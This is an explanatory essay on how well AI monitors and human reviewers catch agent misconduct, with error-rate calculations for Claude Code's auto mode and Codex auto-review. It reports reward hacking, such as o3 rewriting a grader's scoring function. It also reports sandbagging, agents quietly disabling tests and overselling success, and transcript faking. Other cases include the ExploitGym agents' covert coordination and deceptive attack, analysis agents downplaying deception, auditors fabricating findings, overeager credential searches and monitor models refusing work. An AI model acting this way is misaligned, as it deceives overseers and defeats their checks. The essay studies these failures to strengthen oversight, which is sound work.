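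Reviewers would be more useful on the runs where the evidence looks clear, because only about three in eight of those would now contain a saboteur. Reviewing only those runs lowers the total to about 215. So when misconduct is rare, a team may need to check its monitor's most confident accusations before the abstentions.

A team doing these calculations for a real monitor has to estimate the monitor's error rates from test cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the testers produced the attacks.

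## Errors when monitors review finished work

When a monitor reads finished transcripts, its false alarms waste reviewers' time and leave an innocent agent, or the model behind it, under suspicion until someone clears it. Its misses may never be discovered, because people seldom read transcripts that a monitor has passed.

A company may discover misconduct only months after it happens. Anthropic learned in August of one incident from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Legal duties to report serious incidents, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, begin when the company knows about them, so missed incidents go unreported.

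### Testing monitors on METR's transcripts

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured both kinds of error on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts. MALT comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and shows leading models working on METR's own test tasks. In October 2025, METR had people label some of the transcripts for misbehaviour and tested whether models could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson reran those tests with two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

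The monitors looked for reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and sandbagging (hiding an ability, for instance to avoid looking dangerous). At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

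Some of the reward hacking was easy to spot. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that this would fool the official scorer. All the monitors agreed with the human label. They missed some trickier cases, and a model that didn't write down its plan would presumably be harder to catch.

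The sandbagging figure is less certain because most of those transcripts are artificial. Typically, someone told a model to sabotage a task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces, so monitors could do better or worse on real cases.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A deployed monitor may also refuse, and its developers need to record refusals separately. Like an abstention, a refusal leaves the case without a verdict, but it carries no information about the evidence. If the software treats every answer except "yes" as a clearance, it will clear any transcript that the monitor refused to label.

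### Ten thousand coding sessions

The number of false alarms for each real catch depends on how common misconduct is. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports an estimate for real coding work from the AI research organisation Transluce. A model judge read about 8,600 sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. It looked for two behaviours:

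- Overselling success, such as declaring an unfinished task done.
- Monitor evasion, which means weakening the checks on the agent's work without the user's permission. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly did so, much as an agent may have done in the refund case.

A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. In SWE-chat, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

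The table shows what would happen if a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate read 10,000 sessions at these rates of misconduct.

| Sessions with misconduct | Share caught | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 98% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 200 (2%) | 80% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 98% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

This is only an illustration, because it combines catch rates from test tasks with rates of different behaviours in real work. But it is close to a measured result from Raghav's leak detector, where 24% of flags were real leaks at a similar false alarm rate.

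OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which would make 40% of flags correct. With a catch rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%, that ratio holds only if about 3.3% of transcripts contain misconduct. If only 2% did, the same ratio and catch rate would require a false alarm rate of 3%. The ratio therefore can't be applied to a company whose agents misbehave more or less often.

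The experts who labelled Who&When needed about 27 minutes per log. At that pace, reviewing the 686 flags in the first row would take 309 hours, including about 220 spent on innocent sessions. For half of the flags to be right, the team would have to lower the false alarm rate to 2% while still catching as many bad sessions, and for nine in ten to be right, they would have to lower it to about 0.2%.

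Transluce's judge may already produce few false positives on severe cases. Zhang particularly wanted to avoid them there and refined the judge's instructions to do so. The judge reported severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, which after rounding means at most one session. If its false positive rate were above about 0.13%, the probability of so few reports would be less than 5%.

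A judge this cautious may miss more misconduct, which would make the 2% estimate too low. If it caught only half of the 200 guilty sessions and wrongly flagged 0.13% of the others, reviewers would have 113 sessions to read instead of 686, and 88% of the flags would be right. But 100 cases of severe misconduct would go unnoticed instead of four. The low false alarm rate also might not hold for SWE-chat, which has different users and projects.

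A "cannot tell" option would sort the 686 flags into two piles, but it would reduce the reading only if people skipped one of them. If the monitor moved 300 of the false flags and 40 of the true ones to "cannot tell", 45% of the remaining 346 flags would be right, up from 29%. But 12% of the flags moved to "cannot tell" would still be real cases, six times the rate among all sessions, so a team that skipped those 340 reviews would miss 40 real cases.

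Transluce's judge has a milder form of abstention. It must decide whether the behaviour occurred, but it can also mark the case as a "tough call". A reviewer then learns the judge's decision and that the case was close. A plain abstention would leave out the decision.

### Counting misconduct without catching all of it

Hall and Thompson don't think the monitors they tested are good enough to catch every case of misconduct, because catching more of the real cases means sifting through more false alarms. They do find monitors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

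The second job is easier because a known error rate can be subtracted. If *b* is the base rate, *H* the share of misconduct caught and *F* the false alarm rate, the monitor flags a share

*s* = *bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*

of all sessions, and solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*s* − *F*)/(*H* − *F*).

In the illustration, the monitor flags 6.86% of sessions. Publishing that figure uncorrected would overstate the problem more than threefold. The correction reduces it to 2%, plus or minus about half a percentage point of sampling error.

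But the correction works only if the team knows the false alarm rate precisely. Suppose the team assumes a rate of 5%. If the true rate on these sessions is 6%, the estimate becomes 3.1%, and if it is 4%, the estimate becomes 0.9%. False alarm rates can easily move by a point when the transcripts change, so Hall and Thompson's optimism about estimating prevalence needs qualifying where misconduct is rare.

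People can correct this by checking a random sample of the flags. If they read 100 of the 686, they should find about 29 real cases. Multiplying that 29% by the 6.86% of sessions flagged gives an estimated rate of 2.0%, with a standard error of about 0.3 points and no assumption about the false alarm rate. Without a monitor, 100 randomly chosen sessions would contain two real cases on average, and the standard error would be 1.4 points. The same amount of human reading therefore finds more real cases and gives a more precise estimate with the monitor, even though most of its flags are wrong.

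This method leaves out the cases that the monitor missed. It missed only four here, but if it caught 80% of guilty sessions, the estimate would be 1.6% instead of 2%. A sample of unflagged sessions could show how many were missed, though it would have to be large because so few unflagged sessions are guilty.

False alarms distort comparisons less than they distort single estimates. If the false alarm rate is the same in March and in June, it cancels out of the difference between the two months. But the rate may differ between two models that do different work, and Zhang warns against comparing models in the Transluce data because each ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

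### A deceptive act that two reviewers played down

Monitors can also be too lenient with what they read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym contacted each other through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

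METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at an average of one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, and checked what they could by hand.

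These analysis agents often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive.

Another analysis agent, which the investigators asked to review the episode, was even more lenient. It suggested that the first write-up may have overstated the problem, because the agent under review had approval from the message board and, for all it knew, from the repository's owner. But the message board consisted of the other agents, many of them taking part in the same attack, so their approval doesn't excuse anything. An agent that believed it had the owner's permission would also have had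 little reason to write a misleading description.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, reports that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. It gives this episode, a malicious code change with a misleading description, as a representative example of the most severe cases. If the analysis agents played down other acts of this kind, deception may have been more common than the investigators' search suggested.

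Nobody knows why the analysis agents were so lenient. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it was partly reviewing its own model's conduct. METR found no specific evidence that either reviewer had understated the deception on purpose, but could not rule out that the analysis agents lied elsewhere. A simpler possibility is that the reviewers picked up the agents' view of what is reasonable by reading millions of tokens of transcripts, which are mostly the agents' own accounts of events.

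If a monitor reviewing the refund log adopted agent C's perspective, it might accept the complaint that the test was "blocking everything" as a good reason to switch the test off.

The same analysis agents also erred in the other direction. One reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts, and the investigators worried that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. Correcting only for leniency would therefore not have made the analysis reliable.

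Training can also push a model towards false accusations. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a model trained to uncover hidden behaviours in other models by questioning them. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings were, or on whether the auditor identified a planted behaviour, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations worked better, but the false alarm rate stayed low only when the training also included models with nothing to hide. When half of the training used such models, the auditor scored 99.6% on a measure of avoiding false positives. The auditor investigates live models and doesn't read finished logs, so the result is indirect evidence about monitors that review finished work.

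### Where "cannot tell" would have helped the investigators

An abstention option would probably not have fixed the write-up of the malicious code change. The transcript contained the stolen credentials, the harmful code and the false description, but the analysis agent misjudged this evidence. The option might even have made the second review worse. That reviewer questioned whether the owner had given permission, and "cannot tell" would have been an acceptable way to drop the case.

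A form might have helped more if it had asked separately what the code did, how the agent described it, who gave permission, and where in the transcript they gave it. The reviewer would have had no permission from the repository's owner to cite, and leaving that answer blank would have shown how weak its excuse was. Nobody tested this proposal on the incident.

Abstention looks more useful for another part of the investigation. Some attackers had learned to fake their records by running one command while the transcript showed a different one. The analysis agents found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several others, including one from the agent that had started the message board. METR thinks they missed these mostly because the faking was complex and happened in background processes that they struggled to follow. Many transcripts also had gaps.

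If the analysis agents had answered "cannot tell" for every transcript with a gap or a process they couldn't trace, the investigators would have had 96 confirmed cases and a list of unresolved ones to check next. Instead, they could only say that the true number was probably somewhat higher. Abstaining would still require the agents to detect that they had lost track, and a model that overlooks a background process may not detect the omission.

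Some disagreements came from how the question was defined rather than from the evidence. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Letting monitors abstain can't settle which definition to use, and here that choice mattered more than most of the error rates discussed above.

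The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without the agents.

### What many false alarms do to reviewers

Large companies already have more flags than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's published reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Other AI systems filter and summarise those flags, and people read about 50 of the transcripts, or about one in 2,000.

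The filter protects reviewers from false alarms, but it adds another place where a real case can get lost. If *k* is the share of true flags that survive the filter and *u* the share of guilty cases that reviewers wrongly clear, the whole system recognises a share

*H* × *k* × (1 − *u*)

of the misconduct it reads. A monitor that catches 98% sounds excellent. With a filter that keeps half of the true flags and reviewers who miss 10%, the system as a whole catches 44%.

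Those last two figures are invented because none have been published. Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the people who review monitors' flags at these companies. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not thoroughly tested the stages in which models condense the flags and people read them. OpenAI has said it still has to develop standards for how reliable its reviewers must be.

At 50 reviews a week, the 686 flags from the illustration would take 14 weeks to clear, and 5,000 flags from a sudden incident would take almost two years. A company could presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident, since the agents could keep working and causing new flags while the queue grew.

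Evidence on how people respond to unreliable flags is mixed and comes mostly from other fields. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked the findings of AI judges on 120 AI-generated video ads. The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags from a judge that looked for mispronounced words. Seeing many bad flags did not lead them to accept the rest.

They were less strict with findings about the product in the ad, accepting 75% of them. Yet when two reviewers marked 60 of the ads without seeing any findings, only 46% of that judge's flags matched a defect they had marked. If that rate held for all the ads, at least 29 in every 100 findings were ones that reviewers accepted but would not have marked on their own. The reviewers may have accepted false findings, or the judge may have pointed out real defects that people working alone had overlooked, especially as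 one of the two reviewers grew less attentive during the task. The study can't separate these explanations. People may reject a false alarm when they can easily hear that it is wrong, but defer to the machine when they can't easily check.

Transcripts are hard to check, so the greater danger with monitors seems to be that people will defer to their flags. Telling people to verify every flag may not prevent this. Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* discusses automatic number-plate readers in Roseville, California, which misread the plate in 71% of the alerts they sent to the police over two years. The police had a policy of verifying alerts before acting on them, but Forrester objects that this kind of oversight depends on willpower.

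Fatigue is a separate problem. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which deals mainly with people who approve coding agents' actions, finds that safety is highest when the system refers only some risky actions to the reviewer, because each referral uses up the reviewer's attention.

A company can measure these errors by planting cases whose answers it knows. US airport security does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for AI companies. If reviewers caught 29 planted cases of misconduct in a row, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of such cases. At three planted cases a week, this would take about ten weeks. The test would probably underestimate how often reviewers miss misconduct, since people look harder when they suspect a test. The company should also plant innocent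 sessions that look suspicious, because a reviewer who upheld every flag would catch all 29 cases of misconduct.

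## Errors when monitors block actions as they happen

An agent that has proposed a command has to wait until the monitor allows or blocks it, whereas a finished transcript can be reviewed later. If the monitor is unsure, the system can pause the action, run a slower check or ask the user. In the refund case, a monitor that had to approve the 14:40 change could have paused it and asked for the ticket. But each pause delays the work, and users who get too many questions stop reading them.

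### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's monitor is part of a setting called auto mode. Reading files and searching code skip the monitor because they change nothing, and edits to project files skip it because developers can undo them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, need the monitor's approval.

The monitor works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same material with instructions to reason carefully, and its second answer decides whether to block the action. The second stage gets no new evidence, so it can correct a hasty judgment but not one caused by missing information.

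Anthropic published error rates in March 2026 for the first stage alone and for the two together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an unauthorized action that an agent takes while trying to help the user. For example, one agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

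The second stage reverses about 95% of the first stage's false blocks, but it also allows about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. With the second stage, *d′* rises from 2.9 to 3.6 and *c* from −0.1 to 0.8, so reasoning made the monitor better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and also raised its threshold for blocking.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the other two figures for the full system. It presumably comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. The same calculation gives 0.3% to 0.5% for false alarms and 4% to 7% for data leaks. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of 52 cases, so it may be an average over several runs.) The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the monitor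 may miss more often.

A false alarm rate of 0.4% still affects many sessions. If errors are independent, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block. At Gusto, a technology company, about 10% of sessions included a block. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But false alarms alone would produce that share if sessions averaged about 26 actions, so the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

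Anthropic argues that false blocks are tolerable because each one usually requires only a single retry. But innocent agents can also reach the limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is present to take over approvals, the program ends the run. An innocent agent would collect twenty blocks after about 235 actions on average with the first stage alone, or about 5,000 with both stages.

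Three false blocks in a row would have a one in 16 million chance if errors were independent. Errors probably aren't independent, because an agent that has just been blocked often tries something similar, and the monitor may misjudge that too. A pause therefore shows that the agent and the monitor disagree about a task, but it isn't strong evidence that the agent is misbehaving.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan. A few actions still need the user's approval in every mode, such as using a tool the user has put under an "ask" rule.

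### Automatic review in OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It has to request permission for anything outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that answers these requests in the user's place.

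This reviewer gets more evidence than Claude Code's monitor. It reads earlier commands and their results, and according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it can also look up missing facts as long as it changes nothing. It could check who owns a file before letting the agent delete it. In practice, it rarely makes such checks.

In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

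The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false alarm rate is 0.9% of the requests it reviews, or 0.07% of all actions. These rates differ about thirteenfold because their denominators differ, so neither can be compared directly with Claude Code's 0.4%. Users also sometimes approve requests they shouldn't, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be correct denials.

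The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security and checks only the actions that need to leave the sandbox.

When Codex's reviewer denies an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer runs out of time, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, which distinguishes a missing verdict from a denial. The user can overrule a denial to allow one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may deny it again.

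### When the request leaves the answer open

Anthropic found that in most of the overeager actions its monitor missed, the monitor had identified the danger but misread the user's consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor classified this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The monitor could have accurately answered that it couldn't tell whether the user had agreed, and the user could have settled the question in seconds.

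Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how monitors handle limits that users leave unstated. They gave three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. The three monitors approved 54% to 93% of the actions that broke these limits and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. In samples of this size, they were not detectably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

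For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so no monitor had access to it. The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating the limits and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved (%) | Permitted actions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 → 8 | 42 → 2 |
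| Codex | 92 → 20–26 | 10 → 3 |
| Qwen Code | 80 → 20 | 29 → 2 |

Both kinds of error fell, so the monitors had become better at telling the two kinds of action apart. Stating the limits helped the agents even more. When the agents repeated the tasks with a sentence stating those limits, none of the 384 runs included a forbidden proposal.

This supports asking the user when a request is unclear, but it doesn't show how well asking would work. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and a busy user's reply may be incomplete or wrong. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure how often a monitor would have to ask. The error rates are also a poor guide to everyday use. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier version of auto mode on the same kind of task and found that its monitor missed 70% of the forbidden actions it reviewed and blocked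 32% of the permitted ones. They stress that their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 became Claude Code's monitor, it refused all 197 requests for a second-stage judgment, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but false blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

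Recording a monitor's doubt doesn't help if the doubt has no effect on the final decision. Codex's reviewer separately rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low on authorization and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible.

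### Do people catch what a monitor refers to them?

Falling back on the user is safe only if the user notices dangerous commands. Anthropic tested whether users do before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Auto mode's monitor also judged the same commands.

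| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the monitor caught 89%. If the monitor had referred its 937 flags to these testers for a final decision, together they would have stopped only 137 commands, fewer than the testers stopped alone. If it had blocked all 937 and referred the other 116, they would have stopped 943. With the penalties used earlier, referring a command to a reviewer who misses 85% of dangerous commands is never the best choice, however likely misconduct is.

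The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to click through prompts without reading them.

The study may exaggerate how bad a fallback people are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. The commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted, whereas the monitor's misses on real work mostly concerned whether the user had consented, which users are in the best position to judge. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A tester who rejected every prompt would have caught every dangerous command, and Anthropic reports no matching figures for harmless commands in the same sessions.

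Anthropic's figures from real use are harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But the manual sessions may have been riskier from the start. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, for example, who checks every command by hand when working on live systems.

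People did better, though not well, in an independent study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. For one group, a model decided which actions to refer to the participants. It referred all seven, along with three that the task required, and the participants approved the seven 46% of the time. A group that had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time.

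Some of those approvals were probably reasonable. In the group with the model, 84% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 30% let it announce publicly that they were away. Unlike in Anthropic's study, an approval here isn't always a mistake, because a user can grant permission that the original request didn't include.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, in effect abstaining until the action came up. When it did, they approved 133 of the 199 actions that went beyond the task. Putting off the decision didn't make people stricter, although the rates aren't fully comparable because this group saw only the actions that its rules hadn't already settled.

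Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests deadlines as another reason for repeated approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

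Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. They may reject plans because they want better work rather than because they spot a danger, but they are evidently reading them. A monitor that is unsure about a deletion might therefore get a more careful answer by asking the user whether to delete only their own files or everyone's than by asking whether a command may run. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start. It also reports that only 20% of developers log or audit what their agents do, so a wrong approval may also go unnoticed afterwards.

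### Agents that accept false blame

When a monitor wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually only has to try again. A false accusation about finished work can do more harm, because the agent may try to fix something that was already right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* measures how often agents do this, using 365 tasks and 14 models running in Claude Code.

In each task, the agent either completes and verifies a piece of work or takes over correct work with records that support it. The agent then receives a message blaming the work for a later problem without saying how to fix it. The fact that would refute the accusation is in a system the agent can't reach, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Afterwards, the researchers replay a fixed set of events, such as website visits, and count how many now fail.

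In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that there was no replacement certificate and recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway.

The table shows five of the 14 models, including those with the highest and lowest rates.

| Model | Accepted the blame (% of runs) | Damaged correct work (% of runs) |
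|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7 | 60.0 |

The two Claude models damaged work more than twice as often as they accepted blame. In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence in favour of the work and then damaged it. An agent that defends its work in writing may therefore still have damaged it.

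The accusations came from colleagues, files, project instructions and the agent's own supposed history, not from an automated monitor, and the researchers designed them to invite a harmful correction. A monitor's flag could have a weaker or stronger effect. The source of the accusation mattered. When the accusation was part of the project's standing instructions, agents accepted it and made the harmful change in 39.7% of runs.

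A count of false alarms leaves this damage out, but the earlier cost formulas can include it. Suppose a fifth of false accusations lead an agent to break something, and each breakage is as bad as a miss. The penalty for a false accusation then rises from 10 to 30. If reviewers are always right, the monitor should be 93% sure before it flags a case without a review, up from 80%.

The researchers also tested safeguards on the agents themselves. One rule required an agent to have new, checkable evidence before it undid anything already verified. Across two models and four agent programs, this cut the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. Another safeguard blocked irreversible actions once the agent seemed to have accepted the blame or lost track of the evidence, which cut the share to 11%. But every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored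 perfectly. The tests don't show whether agents with these safeguards would still fix their work when an accusation is true.
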